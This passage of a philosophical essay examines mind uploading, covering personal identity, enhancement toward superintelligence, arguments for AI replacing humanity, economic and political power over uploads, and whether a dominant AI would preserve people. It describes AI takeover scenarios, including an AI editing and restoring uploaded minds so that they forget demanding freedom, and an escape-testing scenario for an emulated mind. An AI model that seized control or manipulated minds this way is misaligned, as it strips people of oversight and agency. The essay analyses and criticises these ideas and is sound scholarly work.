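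Specialists in digital minds were even more confident, though they were asked a different question. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 how likely it was that computer systems capable of subjective experience were possible in principle. The median answer was 90 per cent, and 88 per cent for brain simulations in particular. Some participants cited the gradual-replacement argument. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. In the broader PhilPapers survey, 39 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 27 per cent rejected or leaned against it.

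None of these specialists had to say whether an upload would be the same person as the original. Someone could agree with their 90 per cent and still think that uploading is death. Someone else who accepted that figure might think there was an even chance that a conscious upload would be her, which would put her chance of survival at 45 per cent. Those odds would be poor for a healthy person who had to give up her brain, but worth taking for someone with a day to live.

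### Agency without the person

An upload could preserve much of a person's agency without preserving the person. Suppose a diplomat is uploaded so that she can negotiate with AI systems at their speed. The upload remembers her promises, forms plans, weighs reasons and wins concessions. If it has no experiences, it would feel no satisfaction at its successes, but it might still meet most of the conditions that Bratman sets for planners and Dennett sets for persons, since these mainly concern what a being can do. The diplomat's purposes would also continue to shape the world through the upload's actions.

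Searle would object that the upload has no purposes, because its symbols mean nothing to it. Even if he is wrong, the value of its agency depends on who benefits. Biological humans could be grateful for the diplomat's unconscious upload, as they might be for a good AI delegate. But if everyone had uploaded and no upload was conscious, human plans would continue with nobody left to enjoy the results.

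If the upload is conscious but is a new person, it is more like the diplomat's heir. Someone who cares about her work as she did continues it, so her choices still have an effect. That might satisfy a person whose main concern is that beings with human values keep a say in the future. But the diplomat herself has no part in that future, so whether uploading keeps "humans" in power depends partly on whether "humans" means particular people or a tradition that others can carry on.

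Chiriac (2025), in *The Dilemmas of Moral Autonomy in the Transfer of Human Consciousness*, contrasts secular and religious views of whether a transferred mind could govern itself morally. Kant held that people are autonomous when their own reason gives them laws that everyone could follow. Chiriac places Frankfurt's account of the will in the same tradition and concludes that on such views an upload could keep its autonomy if the structure of its will stayed the same. This seems right, but two copies of a person could each reason and choose for itself, so autonomy cannot show which of them, if either, is the original person.

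The religious thinkers whom Chiriac discusses reject the idea that a mind could leave its body behind. Karol Wojtyła, later Pope John Paul II, described a person as a unity of body and soul realised through action. The Protestant theologian Karl Barth grounded personhood in relationships with God and other people, and Dietrich Bonhoeffer held that moral responsibility means existing for others. In Orthodox theology, Dumitru Stăniloae treated having a body as a permanent part of the human calling to share in God's life, while John Zizioulas held that relationships make someone a person. Chiriac concludes from Zizioulas's view that transferring consciousness is conceptually impossible.

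The argument from the unity of body and soul is clear, but it will persuade only people who accept that account of the soul. The argument from relationships is weaker. If relationships make someone a person, an upload that still argues with its sister and comforts its friends seems to have some claim to be one, unless God has no relationship with it. Chiriac also accuses the secular view of repeating Descartes's division between mind and body. The charge does not fit functionalists, who think the mind is something the brain does and expect that a computer could do it too.

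Chiriac also raises the problem of how to divide responsibility between a biological self and a digital one. Locke thought that a person is responsible for the acts they are conscious of having done. Suppose that a year before her scan, Ruth injured a cyclist with her car and drove away. Both the patient and the upload remember doing it, so by Locke's standard each seems to be the driver, and both may feel guilty.

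Locke anticipated part of the problem when he wondered whether one thinking substance might receive the memory of an act that another had committed, and so suffer for something it never did. He trusted God's goodness to prevent this, but a hospital that uploads minds could do it routinely.

Some obligations are easier to divide than others. The cyclist needs compensation only once, so a court could let the patient and the upload split the payment. Both could apologise, and the cyclist might want them to. But if the proper sentence is two years in prison, two years for each would double the punishment for one crime, while one year for each would give neither of them what the driver deserved. If the court punished only the patient, people could escape justice by dying after a scan. But if the upload is a new person who only remembers the crime, it would be unjust to punish the upload alone.

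Responsibility for acts after the scan is clear. If the upload commits fraud on Wednesday, the patient has done nothing wrong, even though the two had the same character on Monday. People who planned to make copies could agree beforehand which copy would take on their debts, property and promises, but the cyclist would have no reason to accept an agreement Ruth made with herself about who was to blame.

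## Whether an upload could become superintelligent and remain the same person

A faithful upload would be no more capable than the person it came from. If a man who could never learn calculus uploaded his brain, the upload could not learn calculus either, even if a fast computer let it think more quickly. To equal a superintelligent AI, it would have to change a great deal after the transfer, and with enough change it might no longer be the same person.

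The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that a calculator implanted in a woman's head would not be much better than one in her hand. Merging with an AI would mean rewiring every section of her brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still hers. Alexander doubts that many people will do this, since surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but it would be a terrible idea. The comparison is weak because many deaf people have welcomed cochlear implants. His chess example is better. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If the same happens in other fields, an upload will have a reason to replace its human parts, as Wiblin warned Buterin.

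### Paying for someone else to become superintelligent

In *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020), which builds on Schneider's book *Artificial You* (2019), Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045 that sells brain enhancements. A customer can buy the arithmetic of a savant or the calm of a Zen master, and she may soon be able to buy Merge, which enhances all her mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. But she has some essential properties, without which she would no longer exist. If Merge removes one of them, she dies, and a superintelligent being with her memories takes her place.

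Which properties are essential depends on the theory of identity. On a biological theory, Merge kills the customer at some point as it replaces her brain. On a psychological theory, Merge may change her memories and personality too much for her to survive. If she is a soul, she needs a reason to think her soul would stay with the enhanced mind. Some philosophers, following Buddha or Hume, think there is no self. A customer who agrees with them has no survival to protect, so she can decide on other grounds, such as whether Merge would reduce suffering.

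People who want to merge with AI often say that the mind is a program, so it does not matter what runs it. Turner and Schneider object that a program is abstract, like an equation, and exists nowhere, whereas a person acts in the world and lives through time. This is a good reason not to identify a person with a file, but it does not rule out identifying her with a program running on a particular machine, because that process has a location, takes time and has effects.

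Turner and Schneider doubt that any experiment could settle which theory of identity is true, because the enhanced customer would remember her earlier life and insist she was the same person whether or not she was. They therefore recommend "metaphysical humility" about claims that people would survive. They also want regulators to make sellers disclose the dispute about identity, as drug companies disclose medical risks, and suggest that customers see a counsellor first, as many patients do before a genetic test.

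They think a customer could reduce the danger by choosing enhancements that keep her memories and personality continuous, and that add to her living brain tissue without replacing it. Even then, too great a change might end her existence. Uploading cannot meet the second condition, and someone who keeps a biological brain cannot match an AI's speed. To follow their safest course for preserving herself, she would therefore have to give up the aim of becoming AI's equal.

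### What a survivor might lose

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement, which he defines as improving important abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans. He accepts smaller improvements, but opposes radical ones even for people who would survive them. He argues that some experiences and ways of life are valuable to beings of one kind but not to beings of another. A mother who loves teaching her son to ride a bicycle might be bored by it if she could predict his every wobble and remark. She would then have lost something she now has good reason to value. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar adds that too much enhancement undermines human identity.

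The mother's later contentment would be weak evidence that she had lost nothing, just as a slave's contentment is weak evidence that he has lost nothing. This holds even if, as an enthusiast might predict, she gained pleasures she cannot yet imagine and did not miss the bicycle. Agar's argument against becoming superintelligent is stronger for people who have a good human life to return to than for people who would otherwise be permanently powerless. A parent might give up many such afternoons if that were the only way to keep a say in her son's future.

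### Four upgrades to a judge

Suppose Elena, a fifty-year-old judge, has survived being uploaded and now wants to become superintelligent. Engineers improve her memory, then her speed, then her senses, and finally rewrite her motives.

On Derek Parfit's rough measure of psychological continuity, two successive days of someone's life are strongly connected if at least half as many memories, intentions, beliefs and traits carry over between them as in nearly everyone's ordinary life. On a theory that uses this measure, a person survives as long as a chain of strongly connected days links them to their earlier self.

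Under other theories, Elena must keep a core self to remain the same person, but the theories differ on what that core contains. In *Identity, Consciousness and Value* (1990), Peter Unger argued that a person's core psychology consists of basic capacities such as having experiences, reasoning and forming simple intentions. Unger also requires physical continuity, so he might deny that Elena survived the upload, but a supporter of uploading could still use his idea of a core. Frankfurt instead held that a person's essential nature consists of what she cannot help caring about.

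| Upgrade | Parfit's continuity | A core of basic capacities | A core of deepest cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| She remembers every case she has heard | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| She thinks a thousand times faster | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| She watches ten thousand trials at once | Survives, if her memories remain | Doubtful, if she no longer has a single point of view | Survives, if she still cares about the same things |
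| She loses her mercy and her love for her son | Survives, if enough else carries over | Survives | Gone |

Better memory might even strengthen Elena's identity. Turner and Schneider argue that devices that recover lost memories can add connections between a person's past and present. But theories of narrative identity, such as Marya Schechtman's, also require her to understand her life as a story. Turner and Schneider discuss SenseCam, a camera worn around the neck whose pictures software can edit into a record of someone's life. If software told Elena's story for her, she might remember more of her life while doing less to make sense of it. Turner and Schneider also worry that people with such memories might live in the past, and that faster thinking might bring more distress. These are reasons to be careful, but becoming anxious would not make Elena a different person.

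The last upgrade creates a problem for Parfit's measure. Elena has far more memories than motives, so she could wake up remembering every day of her son's childhood without caring whether he was alive, and still pass the test. Yet a case Parfit described suggests that a person might not survive the loss of his ideals. A young Russian nobleman will inherit land and intends to give it to the peasants. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and asks her never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. He tells her to think of him as dead if he changes his mind. A continuity theorist could explain this by giving some connections more weight than others, but if the person's ideals get the most weight, the theory becomes much like Frankfurt's.

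Changes to what Elena cares about therefore threaten her more than gains in ability do. She might become far more capable and still love her son. But ten thousand trials at once could change her motives without any engineer intervening, and if mercy made her slower than rival minds, she would be under pressure to remove it.

### The comparison with growing up

A four-year-old who wants to be a fireman may become a tax lawyer. At four, he could not imagine falling in love or reading a statute, and as an adult he remembers almost nothing of being that age. Yet nobody thinks growing up killed him. If he survived that change, perhaps Elena could survive becoming superintelligent.

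One difference is that the boy keeps the same living body and brain, so a biological theory can explain his survival without reference to his memories. Elena, as an upload, has no such body, so her survival has to depend on psychological links or on the continued running of her program.

A rapid change seems to threaten identity mainly when it skips the experiences that would normally produce it. If an eight-year-old went to bed and woke up with the mind of a forty-year-old, his parents might feel that they had lost their son, more because of the missing 32 years of experience than because of the speed. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain could live through 32 years in less than twelve days. If Elena spent those years working, arguing and making friends, she would have grown into her new character, however sudden the change looked to her family.

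Even slow change can leave an upload with little connection to its original self. Suppose Elena loses 1 per cent of her remaining links to her original self every day. Each day's change easily passes Parfit's test, but after a year less than 3 per cent of those links remain. She has survived according to a continuity theory, but Parfit thought direct links matter more than continuity, and she has hardly any left.

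If self-direction is what counts, Elena is better placed than children, who have little control over growing up, because she can choose each upgrade and refuse the next. But editing a motive bypasses her judgement in a way that coming to a new view through reasons and experience does not. It resembles the brainwashing of Beth in Mele's example, although Elena ordered the procedure herself. Once she has removed some of her mercy, she will be less merciful when she decides on the next edit. Even if every version approved of the one after it, the first might be horrified by the last. Elena could protect herself by making each change reversible and letting people she trusts reverse it, as the nobleman trusted his wife. Adults can tell a child roughly what to expect from growing up, but the first upload to become superintelligent would have nobody to ask who had been through the same change.

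The comparison therefore supports changes that Elena grows into through experience much more than it supports edits to her motives, even if she makes those edits slowly and willingly.

### Whether worthy successors would be enough

Some people who welcome superintelligence do not think anybody has to survive the change. Moravec considered his "mind children" humanity's heirs whether or not people uploaded themselves to join them. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who calls succession to AI inevitable and thinks people should not resist it, even though the machines may "displace us from existence". But inevitability alone is not a reason to give up resisting, since doctors try to postpone death even though it has so far been inevitable. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AI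 systems to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did something wrong. Parents would not want one, but they also do not have to let their children replace them by force.

Robin Hanson thinks the family comparison is literally true. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he defines a descendant as a later thing that resembles an earlier thing and was partly caused by it. AI systems qualify because they inherit human culture. A pebble that moves because another pebble hit it also qualifies, though Hanson says such descendants have little value because they inherit few features and soon stop. As one of his readers objected, the definition does not explain why people should care about AI descendants as they care about their grandchildren.

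Some people in the AI industry support these ideas. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry it further. Vox objects that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. A successionist can reply that conscious AI systems would be valuable to themselves too. That would give people a reason to treat such systems well, but the case for letting them replace humanity would need a further argument.

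Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, tries to provide that reason:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with any morally important trait, including consciousness and the capacity for love.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings, such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice.
3. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations if the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
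4. The Earth's resources would support better lives if they went to artificial beings.
5. Therefore humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller supports the third premise with a comparison to global warming. Most people think it wrong to damage the climate for profit, even if the victims would never have existed otherwise. Shiller argues that if changing who exists does not excuse harming future generations, it is hard to see why it would excuse failing to benefit them.

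He would have humanity die out over generations, without killing anyone or stopping anyone from having children. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He would accept keeping a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity. He thinks it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to perfect humans, whose bodies nobody designed for easy repair.

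The argument depends heavily on what people count as a small sacrifice. Many would mind belonging to one of the last human generations, even if they lived in comfort. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, suggests that artificial offspring could make people's lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after them. That might reduce the sacrifice, but people could gain the same benefit by creating artificial offspring while still having human children. Shiller says readers may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

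Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people find it painful to think about the risks of AI, and that the idea of AI replacing humans being good or heroic relieves the tension. A reader replied that the pleasure of having a secret insight could similarly explain fear of AI. Such explanations may account for why a belief spreads, but they are a poor guide to whether it is true.

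### What successors would have to share with us

Alexander would accept successors only if they were conscious, because he thinks a universe without consciousness might have lost everything of value. He would prefer many distinct individuals to a single hive mind, and he would want them to care about art, philosophy and science for their own sake. Any powerful AI would study physics to achieve its goals, but it might have no use for music.

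An upload would start with most of these qualities, an advantage over an AI built from nothing, but it could lose them. Ten thousand copies that constantly shared memories might stop being separate individuals, and an upload under pressure to win every contest might edit out its love of music.

Alexander also considers how the successors would come to power. If aliens arrived to kill everyone and take the Earth, he thinks people should resist, however advanced the aliens were, because superior abilities would not give them a right to human lives. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to use force. Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, thinks a future has moral worth for us only if we can recognise it as human. This condition might exclude Elena after her upgrades as well as an AI. It seems too strict, because people can care whether a strange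 being suffers without recognising its life as human.

### Preserving people and preserving their values

After her final upgrade, Elena has her old memories but is no longer merciful. A separate AI might have learned from her judgments to be as merciful as she was. If Elena, before the upgrade, cares most about future defendants, she should want the AI to judge them. But if she wants to be at her son's wedding and be glad for him, neither the upgraded Elena nor the AI can give her that.

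Preserving values also takes more than preserving a record of them. A researcher at the New York symposium told Vox's reporter that it would be acceptable for no humans to survive, because AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. But an AI could be trained on everything people have written about mercy and predict perfectly what a merciful judge would do without being motivated by mercy.

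If preserving values is enough, people do not have to upload anybody. They could try to give an AI those values directly, which might be easier than enhancing a human mind without corrupting it. But people living under that AI might still have no say in the future, even if their values shaped it. In *Against Against Handover*, Alexander distinguishes "true successionism", in which AI systems kill people or override their interests, from "handoverism", in which people put aligned AI systems in control because this serves human interests. Handover could leave people alive and well, but if they could not take back control, they would live under a benevolent form of AI dominance.

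If the aim is to preserve people as agents, Elena has to keep what she cares about while she becomes more capable. That may leave her weaker than an AI, or than another upload willing to discard its old motives.

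## Who would have power over uploads

An upload needs a computer as a biological human needs a body, but someone else can own the computer. Even if Elena, the uploaded judge, keeps her mercy and her identity through every upgrade, whoever runs her hardware can stop her at any time. By Pettit's definition, the operator dominates her by having that power, even if they never use it.

### What an operator could do

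A jailer can drug, starve or kill a biological prisoner, but the prisoner's body limits what he can do to her mind. Uploading removes most of those limits.

| What the person in control wants | With a biological prisoner | With an upload |
|---|---|---|
| To suspend her | He can sedate her, but she goes on ageing | He can stop her for a century, and she may notice nothing |
| To change her wishes | He can threaten her, lie to her or wear her down | He can edit them, if he understands the model well enough |
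| To make her forget something | He has no reliable method | He can restore yesterday's copy |
| To hurt her secretly | Injuries may give him away | He leaves no physical evidence |
| To get more work out of her | He has only one of her | He can run a million copies |

Restoring an old copy may be the most dangerous of these powers, because it requires no understanding of how her brain works. If she refuses to reveal a secret, the operator can return her to the moment before she refused and try something else. He can do this thousands of times until he finds a lie or threat that works, and she will not remember the earlier attempts. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) warned that someone might combine this kind of repetition with torture or the equivalent of drugs to change what uploads value. He expected that somebody would try it if it worked.

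An upload without protection is therefore easier to dominate than a biological human. The kind master in earlier examples could sell his slave but could not remove the slave's ability to reflect. An operator might be able to do this to an upload, so her capacity for agency is as insecure as everything else she has.

### Failed versions and test subjects

Engineers' first attempt to emulate a person would probably fail. Hanson expected that emulations with important flaws, such as a faulty simulation of the hormones that regulate emotion, would go mad or attempt suicide.

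In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine what testing might involve. In their story, set in 2080, a company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind needs the equivalent of several million years of processing to work as well as that of someone who is dreaming or psychotic, and about another million before she can think coherently. The company then repeatedly tricks her into believing she has escaped, to find out whether she would harm people. When she chooses wrongly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It deletes many versions of her. This stage lasts about ten million years of her time, but less than two calendar years. The company also discovers that she does paperwork best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday.

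Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this treatment seems to wrong Emma, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and unpaid work. They think developers should wait until they can avoid such wrongs, though they do not predict that a typical emulation would suffer all ten or claim that nobody could test one ethically.

The company might say it was protecting humanity from a dangerous mind. Bradley and Saad answer that the company created the danger, and that it deleted many versions of Emma while they were too confused to threaten anyone. This is a convincing argument against deletion but a less convincing one against confinement. Governments sometimes quarantine people who have done nothing wrong, though they should treat those people well and release them as soon as it is safe.

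Someone who wanted to be uploaded could volunteer for the trials, as patients volunteer to test risky drugs. But patients in a drug trial can withdraw. If engineers made 500 faulty versions of Ruth, the dying woman from the earlier example, each might wake up remembering that she had agreed to the trial and beg the engineers to stop. If all the versions are Ruth, she has withdrawn her consent, but if they are new people, they never consented.

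### Ways to protect an upload

The most obvious person to have power over an upload is whoever owns the computer she runs on, and she could avoid this by owning it herself. Hanson suggested that cautious uploads might live in physical bodies, with "skulls" that destroy themselves if anyone breaks in. This would prevent a thief from enslaving an upload, but only by killing her. She would still depend on suppliers of electricity, spare parts and software.

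Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It could protect an upload while she was in storage or being sent between computers. But she has to run in order to think, and computers normally have to unscramble data before working on it. Cryptographers know how to compute with data that stays scrambled, but an upload who used their methods would think far more slowly than everyone else. Encryption also cannot stop the owner of a computer from switching it off.

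If Elena kept spare copies of herself in five countries, no single operator could end her life by deleting one. But thieves could steal any of them, and Hanson warned that a single stolen copy might be turned into millions of slaves. If she feared slavery more than death, she might therefore keep no spare copies.

The law could make it a crime to run, edit or delete an upload without her consent. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects that uploads who can veto copies of themselves would feel more strongly that they own their existence. But officials would have to find violations to punish them. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Hanson's blog, points out that hidden slaves could be running in any object large enough to contain a computer. Inspectors who could search all such objects would have alarming power over uploads.

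These measures would work better together. An upload with her own hardware, a vote and access to an honest court might be no more dominated than an ordinary citizen. But keeping these protections would take money and political influence, and copying threatens both.

### How copying drives down the wage

Maya, an uploaded accountant, works in a market where customers spend $6 billion a year on accounting, however cheap it becomes. At first, 100,000 biological accountants earn $60,000 each. Maya's computer and electricity cost $6,000 a year, so if she borrows money to make a copy of herself, the copy can repay the loan and have plenty left, and so can the next copy.

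| Accountants at work | Yearly wage | What a copy has left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $60,000 | $54,000 |
| 200,000 | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| 500,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $6,000 | Nothing |

Copying stops being profitable when the number of accountants reaches a million. Biological accountants who need $20,000 a year to live would already have left the profession when the number passed 300,000. If cheaper accounting attracted more customers, the wage would fall more slowly, but it would keep falling as long as copying was profitable.

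Maya could refuse to make copies for less than $20,000, but if an equally good upload were willing to accept $6,500, lenders would pay for his copies instead. A few such people would be enough to set the wage for everyone.

Hanson told Gizmodo that an upload's wage would also have to cover a share of its training, plus whatever it took to get two productive uploads to compete for the same type of job. Training would add little to the wage in a large profession. If it cost $5 million to teach Maya a new tax code, a million copies could share the cost at $5 each. In *The Age of Em*, he estimates that almost all wages would fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once a thousand people had been scanned to compete for jobs and engineers had found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Malthus argued that population growth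 pushes wages down to subsistence. According to an Econlib discussion of Hanson's book, this model has failed for biological humans in recent centuries but may finally apply to minds that people can copy like software.

Hanson does not expect these uploads to be miserable. They need not suffer hunger or illness, and would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. Still, they might work twelve hours of every day they experienced, and if Maya could not pay her rent, she would lose the hardware that runs her mind. She could save money by running more slowly, since the cost is roughly proportional to speed. At a thousandth of normal human speed she would need only $6 a year, but she would experience less than nine hours of each calendar year, and most decisions that affected her would be made before she could respond.

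### Slavery and cheap labour

Governments might try to keep uploads' wages up by limiting copying or setting a minimum wage. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* warns that this would make enslaving them more profitable. If an upload costs $10 a year to run and earns $100, a criminal who copies her into a secret computer gains $90 a year. If her wage is barely above $10, he gains almost nothing. The post draws on the economist Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom, which grew when new land made labour scarce and would have let free peasants demand higher wages. It concludes that letting wages fall protects against slavery more robustly than policing does.

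This removes only the profit motive. A thief might still want an upload's secrets or enjoy hurting her. It would also be bleak if uploads were safe only because their labour was hardly worth stealing.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks most uploads would in effect be slaves. He expects people to feel little sympathy for minds they do not regard as human, and the law to reflect this. At first, biological humans would choose which brains to copy, so they could pick docile ones. Masters usually struggle to tell how much a worker could do if he tried, but copying would solve this problem. An employer could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, measure what they achieved, and threaten all the others with terrible pain if they achieved less. Caplan also believes uploads would not be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humans, who would be rich and safe. If he is wrong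 about consciousness, enslaving them would be among the worst things people had ever done.

Caplan was answering *The Future of Slavery*, a post in which Hanson separates control over someone's pain, actions and income. A slave controls none of these, but an upload might owe most of her income to a lender and still choose her work and be safe from torture. Whether Caplan or Hanson is right depends heavily on public sympathy. People might feel little for a stranger's millionth copy, but the first step in Caplan's argument seems doubtful if the first uploads are their own parents and friends.

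### Which uploads would survive competition

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour uploads willing to die for their group. An employer could save an upload's state when she was most alert, run a copy for an hour, delete it and start another for the next task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. An upload who wanted to live would try to escape, but one who shared Parfit's view of identity might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. When wages barely cover the cost of running an upload, even a small advantage would allow groups of willing uploads to outbid everyone else for computers.

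Such groups would also be politically powerful. A government could test one loyal copy thoroughly and use it to staff an entire police force, replacing each officer before experience changed his mind. It might have one officer for every other resident. Shulman observes that such police could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. In war, a group accustomed to deleting and replacing its members might accept a victory that killed 90 per cent of them, which would horrify a population of self-concerned people.

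Hanson doubts that these groups would grow very large. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that copies with different jobs would learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learned. A group that kept restoring a single version would innovate less. Contracts and property rights could also achieve most of the same gains without shared values. For example, an upload could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for itself.

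This is a good objection to a single group taking over the world, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to go on living. The uploads who spread under Hanson's contracts, as in Shulman's groups, would be those who accepted an early end. A group of these uploads may have great influence, but a copy that exists for an hour can exercise its agency only on the task in front of it. It cannot begin any of the long projects that Bratman thinks distinguish human agents.

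In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom considers how competition might also eliminate play, humour, art and conversation, which people spend time on partly because they enjoy them. If these activities didn't earn back the resources they used, minds that gave them up would have more resources for copying themselves. Uploads might also replace parts of their minds with specialised modules that did the same work more efficiently. Eventually, the economy might be full of intelligent activity but have no conscious beings to benefit from it. Bostrom presents this as a possibility and suggests that only a world order able to control evolution could reliably prevent it.

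How far this would go depends on how much engineers could change a brain without breaking it. Hanson assumes they could make only minor adjustments, so he expects uploads to go on falling in love and making friends. He also expects competition to eliminate pleasures that do not contribute to productivity in the long run. Bostrom's worst case would require engineers to know how to take a mind apart and keep only the profitable parts, which is roughly what they would need to know to make an upload superintelligent.

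### Whether cheaper AI would end their leverage

Hanson's uploads have some bargaining power because the economy depends on them. *The Age of Em* assumes that when uploads arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability. Recent progress in AI has made that assumption hard to rely on. In 1994, Hanson accepted that the upload era would end once human-level AI became available at a competitive cost.

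If an AI could do Maya's work for $600 a year, customers would not pay her $6,000. She could not cut her price to match, because she would still have to pay to run her simulated brain. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes how this can happen. At first, machines make workers more productive at the jobs the machines cannot do, so wages rise. Later, machines do most jobs, and wages can fall along with the price of computers.

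Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* adds that new technology might keep human wages up for a time, but that land and energy would eventually become the scarce resources. Uploads would compete with AI systems especially directly, because both need computing power to run. The owner of Maya's computer could evict her and run ten AI accountants instead.

Uploads could still live on investments, as Hanson advised biological humans to do, and some customers might pay extra for a human judge or priest. But a strike by uploads would no longer put pressure on employers or governments. Like biological workers whose labor was no longer needed, uploads would keep their property only as long as someone was willing to enforce their rights to it.

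### One upload, one vote

Elections depend on nobody being able to create adult voters overnight. In a town of 10,000 voters, an uploaded candidate could make 10,001 copies of herself the night before an election, win, and delete them the next day. Each obvious way to prevent this has a drawback.

| Rule | Drawback |
|---|---|
| One vote for each running upload | Whoever can afford the most copies wins |
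| One vote for each original human, shared among the copies | Copies with long and separate lives have almost no vote |
| More votes for uploads who run faster | Whoever can afford the fastest hardware has the most votes |

*3. Uploading*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the second rule with the slogan "One Upload, One Vote". Someone who uploads keeps her vote, and if she makes copies, they must divide it. This removes the incentive to make copies to gain votes. But a copy that left the others thirty years ago, and has since married and changed its politics, would still have only a fraction of a vote. The essay applies the same rule to human rights and moral worth, which is harder to defend because a right not to be tortured can't be divided among a thousand copies the way a vote can.

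Hanson thinks that one vote per upload would work badly and that weighting votes by speed might be feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Weighting by speed has some merit because uploads running at different speeds would experience very different amounts of time under the same government. Between elections held every four years, an upload running a thousand times faster than a human would experience 4,000 years, and one running a thousand times slower would experience about a day and a half. However, weighting by speed would give the most power to those who were already richest.

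No rule would help if operators could edit uploaded voters. A secret ballot protects a biological employee because her employer cannot see how she votes. An employer who ran her as an upload could find out how she would vote and change her mind before she voted.

### The people who stay behind

Uploads who did win freedom and the vote could threaten biological humans. They might outnumber biological voters, work faster and eventually own most of the economy. This could happen without violence, through rights that biological humans had granted because they thought it was just. It could happen even if uploads had ordinary human values. A kind and reasonable upload might notice that the energy needed to keep one biological human alive could run many uploads, and wonder whether it was fair to use so much for one person.

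*3. Uploading* calls uploading more dangerous than AI. It argues that people should not trust uploads with superhuman abilities merely because uploads have human values, since Stalin had human desires too. Most uploads would also be in danger, because a dictator who improved himself faster than everyone else could use thought police, torture and mind control more effectively in a virtual world. The essay concludes that people would need a trustworthy AI, at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload, to enforce the law. If nobody could overrule this AI, uploading would lead to rule by a benevolent AI, which it was supposed to prevent.

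Biological humans could instead keep uploads under control. In the comments below the essay, its author warned that a technologically advanced society cannot safely oppress a large class of people, because even a few angry people could do enormous damage. One reader replied that the troublemakers "can just be powered down". Another proposed editing and monitoring an uploaded human if humanity were desperate, but admitted that this was dystopian. Either policy would preserve biological humans' power by denying uploads the freedom they had uploaded for.

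Hanson recommends integrating uploads into society. He points out that short people do not rise up against tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall. If uploads lived, worked and traded with everyone else, they would have similar reasons to keep the peace. He thinks that heavy taxes or treating uploads as property would make rebellion more likely. His comparison is reassuring about groups with similar abilities and interests, but uploads could think a thousand times faster than other people and double their numbers in a week.

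### Minds that a dominant AI keeps

A dominant AI might upload people for its own reasons. Researchers disagree about whether an AI with aims unlike ours would preserve humans at all. In a 2024 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it would not leave Earth its sunlight merely because Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's output. He compared the AI to a man with $170 billion, who does not give $77 to everyone who asks, although $77 is about the same fraction of his wealth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that even a slight concern for people might be enough for an AI to spare them, because doing so would take so few of its resources. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agrees that keeping people alive would take few resources, but thinks that many could still die while the AI was taking power.

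Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares has suggested that an AI might record human minds in order to trade them to aliens. An AI that cared faintly about people might also prefer recordings to living humans, since recordings need no food, land or air. It is doubtful that this would count as sparing anyone, because a recording that isn't running does not think, choose or feel. It has none of the four aspects of agency, and could regain them only if someone started it.

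If the AI ran the minds in a virtual world, their capacity for agency would have the best chance of surviving, since a faithful emulation can still reflect and give reasons. They could also exercise it if the AI let them make their own decisions. Other real people might share the world, so their choices could have some real effects, unlike choices in Nozick's experience machine, where the effects are wholly illusory. They could marry, quarrel and found towns, but they would have no influence outside the virtual world.

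Uploads would have no security against an AI that could restore and edit their minds, and they might not know which of their wishes were their own. If a town of uploads voted to demand its freedom, the AI could restore everyone to their state before the vote and change whatever had made them want freedom. The townspeople would not know that they had ever asked for it.

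## Whether uploading could arrive before AI dominance

Uploading could prevent AI dominance only if people could use it before AI systems gained the final say. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm.

### Mapping, recording and running a brain

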